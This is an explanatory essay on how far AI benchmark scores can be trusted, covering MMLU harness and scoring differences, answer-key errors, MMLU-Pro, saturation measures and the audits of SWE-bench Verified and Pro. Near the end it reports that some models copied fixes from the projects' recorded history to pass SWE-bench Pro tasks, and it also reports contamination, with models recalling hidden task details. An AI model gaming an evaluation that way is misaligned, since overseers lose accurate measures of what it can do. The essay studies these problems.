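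Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why the order might survive. Each system has a skill s, and each image has a difficulty drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between skill and difficulty, which gives an overall accuracy of:

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. Suppose two systems have skills of 2 and 1.5, and σ is 1. On a test with mean difficulty 0, they score 92.1% and 85.6%. If the mean difficulty rises to 0.5, they score 85.6% and 76.0%. Both scores fall, but the better system's lead grows from about 6.5 points to about 9.5, so harder images alone can produce a slope above 1.

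The model holds only if a single skill determines performance. If some systems are also better prepared for one kind of test, their ranking can change on another. The classifiers of the ImageNet era mostly trained on the same images, so their preparation was similar. Language models, however, learn from different collections of web text, which their developers choose and often keep private.

### Models that prepare for the test

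*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) tests the effect of what the researchers call "training on the test task". For example, a developer might include many multiple-choice questions in the training data, or choose the data according to how well trial models do on popular benchmarks. This differs from contamination because the model need not see any actual test items, and the researchers do not regard it as cheating.

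They compared 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All were base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into chat assistants. The researchers estimated the advantage of models trained after November 2023 with this equation:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is the computing power used for training, and r is the score from guessing. The constant c marks the point where models begin to beat guessing, and α is the rate at which they improve after that. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. That advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

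Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training before the test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer ones no longer had a significant advantage. Models moved in the rankings by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, where one model moved by 21.

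Memorised answers might have caused the original advantage, so the researchers changed the format of the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when the test measured which answer a model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. They had a large advantage when the same questions appeared as multiple choice with lettered options. On MMLU, switching from lettered options to the continuation format made the advantage disappear. Practice at multiple choice would produce this pattern, but memorising particular answers would not.

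This is strong evidence that a raw ranking of language models can mislead. The right response depends on the purpose of the comparison. Hardt compares the models to students, one of whom may simply have crammed more for the exam. Someone who wants to know which training method is more efficient should allow for the cramming, but someone who wants to use a model as it is may not care why it is good at mathematics.

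Preparing a model for some benchmarks can also help it on others. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes over 500 models trained to study the effect of choosing documents that resemble benchmark examples. This selection method worked as well as roughly doubling the computing power spent on a strong existing dataset. When the researchers chose documents to match a varied group of benchmarks and tested the models on different ones, the method still matched or beat the alternatives.

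Preparing models equally takes a lot of computing, and suitable training data may not exist. The evaluator also needs to train the models, which the developer of a hosted model may not allow. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a less demanding method. It trains each model on one example from the benchmark, then uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, on the remaining questions. Model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, had differed but became much more similar after this training. This supports an amended form of Hardt's claim, in which rankings carry over once the models have had similar preparation. But the method trains models on the same questions it later uses to score them, so its results are not comparable with ordinary scores.

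Combining many tasks into one ranking creates a further problem, because adding a weak model can change the order of the others. Suppose model A comes first and model B second on one task, and they swap places on another, so their average ranks are equal. If a weak model is added that places between them on the first task and last on the second, A's average rank is still 1.5, but B's worsens to 2, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt's essay reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can change the order at the top.

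Adaptive overfitting has also returned in a new form, because researchers now use benchmark items to search for better prompts. If someone tries 20 prompts on 200 items, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 70% with independent errors, the best one will score about 76% by luck. On 50,000 items the same search would add only about 0.4 points, so ImageNet's size protected it in a way that small language benchmarks are not protected. Real prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same items, which makes the effect smaller. But if one group searches hard for a good prompt and another uses the default, luck can still change which model scores higher.

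Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse and propose a correction called SIREN. After the search, researchers freeze a shortlist of prompts and take a pool of items that the search did not use. They repeatedly split this pool in two, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score the result, and average over the splits. In experiments with eleven models on MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU, reporting the winner's score could be too optimistic and could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped. The method's statistical guarantee covers the frozen shortlist but not a new search. It also needs spare test items, which a benchmark with a few hundred questions can hardly provide.

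## MMLU: errors, rival versions and saturation

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a large public test that much of the field has used to evaluate language models, roughly as ImageNet has been used for image classifiers. It asks multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Since it came out in 2020, researchers have run it with different prompts and scoring rules, and have published corrected and harder versions. Two scores labeled "MMLU" may therefore come from tests with different questions, prompts or scoring rules.

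### How students collected the questions

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Undergraduate and graduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources. Some subjects appear at several levels. High School Psychology has questions like those in Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit, while Professional Psychology uses practice questions for a professional exam. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, according to Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*. Every subject has at least 100 test questions, plus five that testers can put in the prompt as solved examples.

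MMLU was easy to adopt because software can mark the answers and a single average covers subjects from US foreign policy to college mathematics. It also left plenty of room for improvement. Crowdworkers got 34.5% on a test where guessing gets 25%, and MMLU's creators estimated that experts in each subject would get about 89.8%. The creators expected it to be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

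MMLU was exposed to contamination from the start because it used free online material, so a model could have been trained on some of the questions before MMLU existed. Its creators considered training on the internet part of the design, since they wanted to know how much useful knowledge a model could extract from it.

### Two scores for LLaMA 65B

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that LLaMA 65B, a model from Meta, scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. To find out why, Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs for running the test: the original code from MMLU's creators, Stanford's HELM, and a harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used. These are the scores for seven of the eight models, in per cent:

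| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA 65B scored almost 15 points lower under the EleutherAI harness than under the original code, a drop nearly three times its original-code lead over LLaMA 30B. The ranking also changed, with Falcon-40B trailing LLaMA 65B by 6.6 points under HELM but leading it by 3.9 under the EleutherAI harness. The EleutherAI harness raised the weakest models' scores and lowered the strongest models' scores, so the gap between the best and worst shrank from about 38 points under the original code to 19.

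All three programs used the same questions and gave five solved examples first. Their prompts differed slightly. The EleutherAI harness, for instance, left out the line naming the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options. The scoring rules differed much more:

- The original code looks at the probability the model gives to each of the letters A, B, C and D as its next word, and counts the likeliest letter as its answer. A model can get the mark even if it would really have written something else entirely.
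- HELM has the model write its answer and gives a mark only for the right letter.
- The EleutherAI harness, in the version the leaderboard used, calculated the probability of each complete answer, including both the letter and the text after it.

The harness calculates the probability of a complete answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This can put longer answers at a disadvantage. Suppose the right answer has ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, and a wrong one has three with a probability of 0.6 each. The right answer scores 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 and the wrong one 0.6³ ≈ 0.22, so the model fails the item even though each token of the right answer was more probable. A harness can adjust for length, but this is another setting that may differ between groups.

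The scoring rule may not explain the whole gap. Users in a Hugging Face forum discussion described a fault in how the harness split text into tokens, which put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. One user reported that the scores looked normal after two fixes. Nobody in the discussion separated the effects of this fault and the scoring rule.

Volunteers then changed the EleutherAI harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model. This fixed the leaderboard, but scores copied from the old version were not comparable with the new ones. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes an archive that keeps both LLaMA scores as valid records and stores the settings with them. That seems right, since each is an accurate record of what a particular program measured.

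Choosing one scoring rule for all models is difficult. The original rule may help weak models too much, because it rules out every reply except the four letters. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which the developers of hosted models do not always provide. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, had models write the letter instead. It gave every model the same five examples per subject and used the same prompts for all of them except Anthropic's Claude. It published every prompt and reply, and compared its scores with those the developers had reported.

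### MMLU-Redux checks the answers

Even with one harness, a model loses a mark for a right answer if the answer key is wrong. MMLU-Redux drew 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects and checked all 5,700 by hand. As Wolfe reports, annotators returned to the original source where they could find it and otherwise used a trusted one, such as a government website. In several subjects with many errors, three people annotated the questions so that their agreement could be measured.

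"Are We Done with MMLU?" estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, including 57% in Virology. A model that knew everything would score 93.5% if it were marked wrong on every faulty question, or about 95% if it got a quarter of them right by chance. The real limit could be higher, because some faulty questions are poorly worded but have a correct answer key. Still, when top models score in the nineties, the faulty questions may matter more than the differences between the models.

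Removing the errors also changed rankings within subjects. Llama-3.1-405B rose from 16th to first in Virology, and Qwen-2-72B-Instruct fell from first to eighth in College Chemistry. The audit gives good reason to ignore the old Virology ranking but weaker reason to trust the new one, because only about 43 of the 100 questions passed. A score of 80% on 43 questions has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so several models could easily trade places by chance.

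MMLU-Redux uses MMLU's own questions, so anyone who kept a model's answers can regrade the 5,700 audited questions with the corrected key, without running the model again. This is not possible with only the old average. Adding a few points to that average would not correct it either, because models differ in how many of their answers to the faulty questions matched the original key.

### MMLU-Pro starts a new scale

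MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, made because scores on the original had begun to bunch together. According to Wolfe, it merges MMLU's 57 subjects into 14 and leaves out the 5,886 questions that most of eight models had answered correctly. It adds harder questions from sources such as TheoremQA and SciBench, two collections of science and mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo extracted the answers to these new questions and wrote plausible wrong options, and people checked the results. MMLU-Pro also raises the number of options from four to ten. After more checks by people and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the test had about 12,000 questions.

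Models mostly score lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, and the gaps between models tend to be wider. MMLU-Pro scores also change less when testers reword the prompt. These are useful improvements, but the new scores cannot be compared with older MMLU scores.

Part of the difference comes from guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among m options on the rest, its expected score is:

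score = k + (1 − k)/m

A model that can answer half the questions and picks at random on the rest scores 62.5% on average with four options per question, but 55% with ten, because random picks are right less often.

The MMLU questions that remain in MMLU-Pro cannot simply serve as anchor items to link the two scales, because a question with six extra wrong answers is a different item. A model may reject the three original wrong answers and still choose one of the new ones. Connecting the versions properly requires running the same models on both, or estimating the relation statistically from models tested on several benchmarks.

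The MMLU questions in MMLU-Pro were filtered to keep those that most of its creators' eight models failed, so they are bound to be hard for those models. A model outside that group may do better on MMLU-Pro partly because it has different weaknesses. The questions from other sources did not go through this filter, which should reduce the effect. The US Bureau of Standards had a similar problem in 1987, when it chose old speech recordings on which BBN's system had made mistakes.

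### Which questions still tell models apart

An average can't show which questions are too easy, which are faulty and which still separate good models from bad ones. Educational testers have long used two simple statistics for this, and Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, apply them to MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Write x for a model's mark on item i (1 if right, 0 if wrong), S for its total on the whole benchmark, and M for the number of models. Then:

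difficulty: p = (sum of x over all models)/M

discrimination: r = correlation between x and (S − x), across models

The difficulty index, p, is confusingly named because a high value means an easy item. Discrimination compares success on one item with success on all the others. It approaches 1 when the models that do well on the other items get this one right and the rest get it wrong.

In this example, five models answer four items. To keep the arithmetic short, one score on the other items serves for all four columns.

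| Model | Score on other items | Item W | Item X | Item Y | Item Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 70 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 80 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Difficulty p** | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| **Discrimination r** | | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | undefined |

Items W, X and Y are equally difficult, but only W helps rank these models. Results on X are noise. Y ranks the models backwards, which tends to happen when the answer key is wrong, because the strong models give the right answer and are marked wrong. Every model gets Z right, so it can't show which is better, though it might have been a good item when models were weaker.

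Jiang and colleagues took their data from OpenEval, an archive of models' responses to individual questions. They analysed 66 models from before November 2023 on 567 MMLU items, and 72 models from after June 2024 on 1,000 MMLU-Pro items. The table groups the items by the share of models that got them right. It omits 22 MMLU-Pro items on which every model got the same mark, because their discrimination is undefined.

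| Models that got the item right | MMLU items | Average discrimination | MMLU-Pro items | Average discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 20–40% | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 40–60% | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 60–80% | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 80% or more | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

A quarter of the MMLU items fall in the top row. Fewer than one in five models got them right, which is worse than guessing, and success on them was almost unrelated to success on other items. Hard questions with a tempting wrong answer could cause this, as could errors in the answer key. MMLU-Pro has a smaller share of such items. Weighting the rows by their size gives an average discrimination of about 0.46 for MMLU-Pro and 0.23 for MMLU.

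MMLU-Pro was already becoming easy, however, even though its creators had deleted thousands of easy questions. For 373 of the 1,000 items, at least 80% of the newer models answered correctly. An item that nearly all models get right can still distinguish the weakest models, if they are the ones that fail it, but it does little to separate the leaders.

Different groups of models took the two tests, so the table can't show how much of the contrast comes from better questions. Discrimination depends on how widely the tested models vary, and difficulty depends on how good they are. To check that their MMLU-Pro figures were stable, Jiang and colleagues resampled from a larger group of 122 models and removed each developer's models in turn, and the items kept much the same order of difficulty and discrimination. But this check only covers changes among the models that took MMLU-Pro. A proper comparison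 would need the same models to take both tests.

They also looked for groups of questions on which models tended to succeed or fail together. On MMLU-Pro, the four main groups seemed to reflect kinds of thinking, such as multi-step calculation and simple recall, more than school subjects. The researchers used GPT-5 to draft the group labels and then revised them, so this interpretation is tentative. If it holds, two models with the same MMLU-Pro average may be good at different things.

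To find bad questions, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, ranked six models by overall performance and had each answer every question 20 times. They flagged a question for review if stronger models did worse on it than weaker ones by more than chance would readily explain. They flagged 27% to 32% of the MMLU questions they analysed, depending on the set of models.

That is four or five times the error rate from the MMLU-Redux audit, but a flagged item doesn't necessarily contain an error. The method flagged 48% to 58% of the items in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that experts had written and checked. It probably flags some sound questions because they mislead models that know a little more than their rivals. The flags can help decide which items a person should read first, but deleting every flagged item automatically would be a mistake.

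### Counting saturated benchmarks

Top scores have also converged on many tests other than MMLU. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks, including MMLU and five of its offshoots. The researchers drew candidates from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025 and from highly cited papers, then added others to cover more languages and formats.

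For each benchmark, they took the highest score, s₁, and the fifth-highest, s₅, and asked whether the gap between them was large compared with the statistical noise. The calculation has three steps:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/N]

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when noise could explain the gap between the five models' scores, and near 0 when the scores clearly differ. In the usual standard error formula, N is the number of items, n. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n instead, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands and they did not want the largest to dominate the results.

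By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of these had an index of at least 0.9. The main finding, that nearly half are saturated, depends heavily on the choice of N.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 93%. The square root of 500 is about 22.4, so the noise and the index are:

SE = √[(0.0475 + 0.0651)/22.4] ≈ 0.071

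R = 0.02/0.071 ≈ 0.28, and the index ≈ 0.92

With all 500 items in the formula, the same scores give:

SE = √[(0.0475 + 0.0651)/500] ≈ 0.015

R = 0.02/0.015 ≈ 1.33, and the index ≈ 0.17

The benchmark's saturation rating goes from "very high" to "low" without any change in the models or the questions. If the top score is 95%, a 500-item benchmark counts as saturated under the default formula when the fifth model is within about 4.6 points of the top. With the full n, that margin shrinks to about 0.9 points.

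Neither version gives an obviously correct count. The default treats 500 questions as 22, which greatly exaggerates the noise. But with the full n, the cutoff of 0.7 is very strict. A conventional 95% test separates two models only when R is above 1.96, which corresponds to an index below about 0.02. In the example, the test could not separate the first model from the fifth, yet the index of 0.17 would put the benchmark in the "low" category. Both versions also use the unpaired calculation. A paired one would need item-level data, which leaderboards rarely include.

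Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their results depended on two of their choices. When they switched from the square root of n to the full n, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category, out of five. Using the third-best model instead of the fifth left 48.3% in the same category. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both cases. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

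Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models are indistinguishable and close to its ceiling, but their index takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it doesn't test the second condition. Five models stuck at 40% would look as saturated as five at 99%. Akhtar and colleagues call the first case stagnation and accept that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. The difference matters when deciding whether to retire a benchmark, because a stagnant one may become informative again when a new kind of model arrives.

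Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of the index. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. This trend was modest and not statistically significant by itself, but age remained one of the stronger factors in a model that included many other properties. Larger tests were less saturated, as expected, since more questions can reveal smaller differences. But this result is partly built into the formula, which always gives a lower index to the larger of two benchmarks with the same top and fifth scores.

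The study found no sign that keeping test data private delays saturation, and it recommends that creators not rely on secrecy alone. The evidence is thin because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Suppose about 48% of public benchmarks are saturated and privacy halves that rate to 24%. A sample of four private benchmarks would still include two or more saturated ones about a quarter of the time, so the study can't rule out a large benefit. Private data might also prevent models from memorising answers without preventing saturation, since real improvement can also bring scores close to the maximum.

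The comparison of answer formats is more informative. The 28 benchmarks with multiple-choice or similar formats were about as saturated as the 31 that ask for free answers, so changing the format alone probably would not have kept MMLU useful for much longer. Expert-built benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, though the researchers warn that the groups also differed in age, which makes the comparison uncertain.

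### MMLU and MMLU-Pro in 2026

MMLU and MMLU-Pro both remain in use, and Wolfe describes MMLU as still popular, but much of the recent work uses them to study evaluation itself. Hu and colleagues were collecting new responses to MMLU in 2026, and SIREN, a study of prompt tuning from the same year, ran eleven models on MMLU-Pro. MMLU suits research on evaluation because researchers know its faults well and have many earlier results to compare with.

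MMLU is also still used in translation. Stanford CRFM includes a translated version in its Arabic leaderboard, where it has tested models such as Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Next. Akhtar and colleagues' sample contains OpenAI's multilingual version, MMMLU, along with Global-MMLU and a version for Indian languages. Their survey of developers' reports ends in November 2025, so it can't show which companies still publish MMLU or MMLU-Pro scores for their 2026 models.

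For the strongest models, a small gain on either test is now weak evidence of progress. But a question that they all answer correctly may still distinguish between smaller models, such as those in the main series of Hu and colleagues' study, which range from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

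## SWE-bench Verified: from curated standard to withdrawal

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks in which a model has to repair real software. A repair counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests, whereas grading an MMLU answer only requires comparing one letter with an answer key. The tasks are closer to real work than MMLU questions, but the tests can be unfair in ways that are hard to spot, and the tasks' old software needs upkeep. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

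### One task from issue to score

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. One task concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". Programmers call such a report an issue and a project's collection of code its repository.

The model receives the issue and the repository as it stood before the original programmer's fix. It has to find the faulty code and write a patch, a set of edits. The harness applies the patch and then runs two kinds of test that the model never sees. Tests of the first kind failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it. Here, one checks that `kernS` returns the right expression for the user's example. Tests of the second kind passed before and after the fix, and they check whether the patch has broken anything else. The model gets credit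 only if every test passes.

For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built 2,294 of these tasks from 12 Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and kept those that the project had accepted and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and dropped the task if no test went from failing to passing. This needed little human labour, but it assumed that tests written to check one programmer's fix would also be fair to a different fix.

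### The screening of 2024

That assumption was often wrong. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test required the function to give a warning with particular wording, which the project's programmers had settled on in a later discussion, so a model that made the setting work would fail.

OpenAI cared about this because it used SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. Unfair tests could make a model look less capable of working on its own than it was. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. Each task received ratings from three developers, who scored from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any developer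 gave it a 2 or 3 on either question or reported another major problem.

The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. To reduce these to 500, OpenAI kept as many as it could of the tasks that would take a programmer over an hour and chose the rest at random.

GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, solved 16% of the original tasks with its best agent software and 33.2% of those in Verified, although the model itself hadn't improved. Verified has a larger share of quick fixes, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which supports OpenAI's view that the original set had underestimated models' abilities. The screening also removed some solvable tasks. If every rejected task had been impossible, GPT-4o's score should have roughly tripled, to about 50%. Its actual score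 suggests that it could solve around 8% of the rejected tasks, but this is a rough estimate because OpenAI also changed the harness.

### Keeping old software running

An MMLU question is only text, but a SWE-bench task needs an old version of a project, a suitable version of Python and the other software the project depends on. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review by Brand and Denain (2025) for the research institute Epoch AI, reports that half of the issues in Verified date from 2020 or earlier. If any of the required software is missing or has changed, a test can fail even though the patch is right.

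The new harness therefore runs each task in a Docker container, which packages the software the task needs. Some tasks still broke. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the institute leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, for example because a test needs internet access. OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks. Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, then fixed the remaining tasks for its later models.

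These omissions usually matter little. Leaving out the 16 tasks that Epoch omits would change GPT-5 Mini's score on one SWE-bench leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. In principle the effect could be larger. A score of 75% on 477 tasks could be anything from about 71.5% to 76% on all 500.

A container can also contain the answer. A repository normally includes a record of every change to the code, so a model could find the human fix if the record continues past the date of the issue. Epoch deletes the later part of the record and blocks internet access.

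Scores depend much more on the scaffold, the software that lets a model open files, run commands and edit code. Brand and Denain report that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model with a scaffold called Agentless, while Epoch got 33% with its own tools. Some models often failed to use those tools correctly, and a failed tool call could make them fail the task.

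In February 2026 Epoch upgraded its scaffold, containers and limits on how much text a model could process, and scores rose significantly. It reran the most important models, and its main graph now shows only results from after the upgrade. This keeps the graph consistent but excludes older models that Epoch didn't rerun.

The SWE-bench team also runs a "bash only" comparison, in which every model uses the same simple agent and works by typing commands. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a new round of these tests because the models' developers had not run them themselves. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it was abandoning Verified.

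### From 2% to 95%

These scores come from different sets of tasks and different scaffolds, so they do not form a single series:

| Date | System | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Claude 2 | Original 2,294 | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | Best agent on the leaderboard | Original 2,294 | 20% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o with Agentless | Verified | 33.2% |
| By June 2025 | Claude 3.7 with a custom scaffold | Verified | 70.2% |
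| About August 2025 | Best reported result | Verified | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Best reported result | Verified | 80.9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, developer's own figure | Verified | 95.0% |

The first three rows are now only of historical interest. Claude 2 could not explore the repository or run anything. Search software chose files for it to read, and it had to write a patch straight away. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the human programmer had edited, its score rose to 4.8%.

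The 95% comes from a leaderboard that the agency Digital Applied (2026) examined, where 99 of the 100 entries were self-reported. It is weaker evidence than a result from an independent tester.

### The audit of February 2026

The best score had risen by only six points in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found. The reviewers judged that about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description.

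In 49 of them, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task was to change Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features missing from the description. A SymPy task, for instance, described one fault, but its tests covered three because the original programmer had fixed all three at once. The remaining seven had other problems.

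The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, and the audit identified flaws in about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose the audited tasks because o3 often failed them. Unfair tests are a common reason for failure, so these tasks should have more of them than the rest of the set. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, reporting that at least that share was flawed. If that were true, and the flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score above 40.6%, about half the best score at the time.

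The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Since o3 could solve them reliably, their tests probably do not reject every correct answer, but some may accept bad ones. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed patches to their own projects that had passed the tests, and they would have rejected many of them. Those projects account for only 95 of the 500 tasks, but the result shows that a passing score can overstate the quality of a repair.

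Epoch had earlier estimated that between 5% and 10% of Verified was faulty. Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the top five systems could solve, examined 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two systems had solved gives about 10%. OpenAI examined a larger group of difficult tasks and found faults in 59% of them, compared with 35% in Brand and Denain's sample. The line between a hard task and an unfair one is partly a matter of judgment, which may explain some of the difference. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although its page still quotes the lower estimate.

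### Evidence that models had seen the tasks

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, required a setting called `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task in Verified. GPT-5 was given the answers and had up to 15 turns to draw out details, while a second model judged how much each reply revealed. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced details of the issue and the exact change to the code when given only a task's ID. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 gave the exact condition that a human-written fix had added.

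This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training, but much weaker evidence of how much that raised their scores. OpenAI published striking examples without estimating how many points each model had gained. It did find that models that had seen a task were more likely to solve it, partly because they knew requirements that the issue left out.

Contamination was hard to avoid because the issues and their fixes were public, and nearly half of the tasks came from Django. Jimenez and colleagues had planned for this by making it easy to add new issues, so that testers could use ones written after a model was trained. But Verified stayed frozen, and adding to it would have meant paying people to screen more tasks.

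The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might also have had a strategic motive, since contamination in a benchmark can inflate rival models' scores. That is possible, but OpenAI's evidence also pointed to contamination in its own model.

### SWE-bench Pro and a second withdrawal

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. When most leading models scored above 70% on Verified, Scale Labs reported that the best two, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, solved only about 23% of Pro. Eight months later, the top score on Pro was 80.3%.

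In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of all public tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each task, and their review found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

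These percentages use the whole public set as the denominator, so they avoid the exaggeration of applying 59.4% to all of Verified. They may be too low if there are faults among the 445 tasks that the filter passed. On the other hand, the engineers reviewed only suspicious tasks, so the study can't show how often they would call a sound task broken.

Some faults were tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space while the hidden test required two. Other tests let incomplete solutions pass.

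By then Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' recorded history, a weakness Epoch had removed from its version of Verified. Replacing Pro with DeepSWE changed the order of the leading systems. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points on the company's coding index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73.

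Neither benchmark's creators appear to have published a detailed reply to the audits. The SWE-bench team's website still presents Verified as a set for reliable evaluation. According to *SWE-bench Pro*, a guide by the software vendor Morph, Scale's leaderboard for Pro was still online in September 2026 but had no results for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. A benchmark can therefore remain public after a major developer abandons it but lack results for some new models.

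### Which gains survive the flaws

Between August 2024 and February 2026, the best reported score on Verified rose from GPT-4o's 33.2% to 80.9%, a gain of 47.7 points. If GPT-4o had failed all 82 tasks that OpenAI later judged faulty, and the newer system had passed every one from memory, those tasks would account for 16.4 points, leaving a gain of about 31 points.

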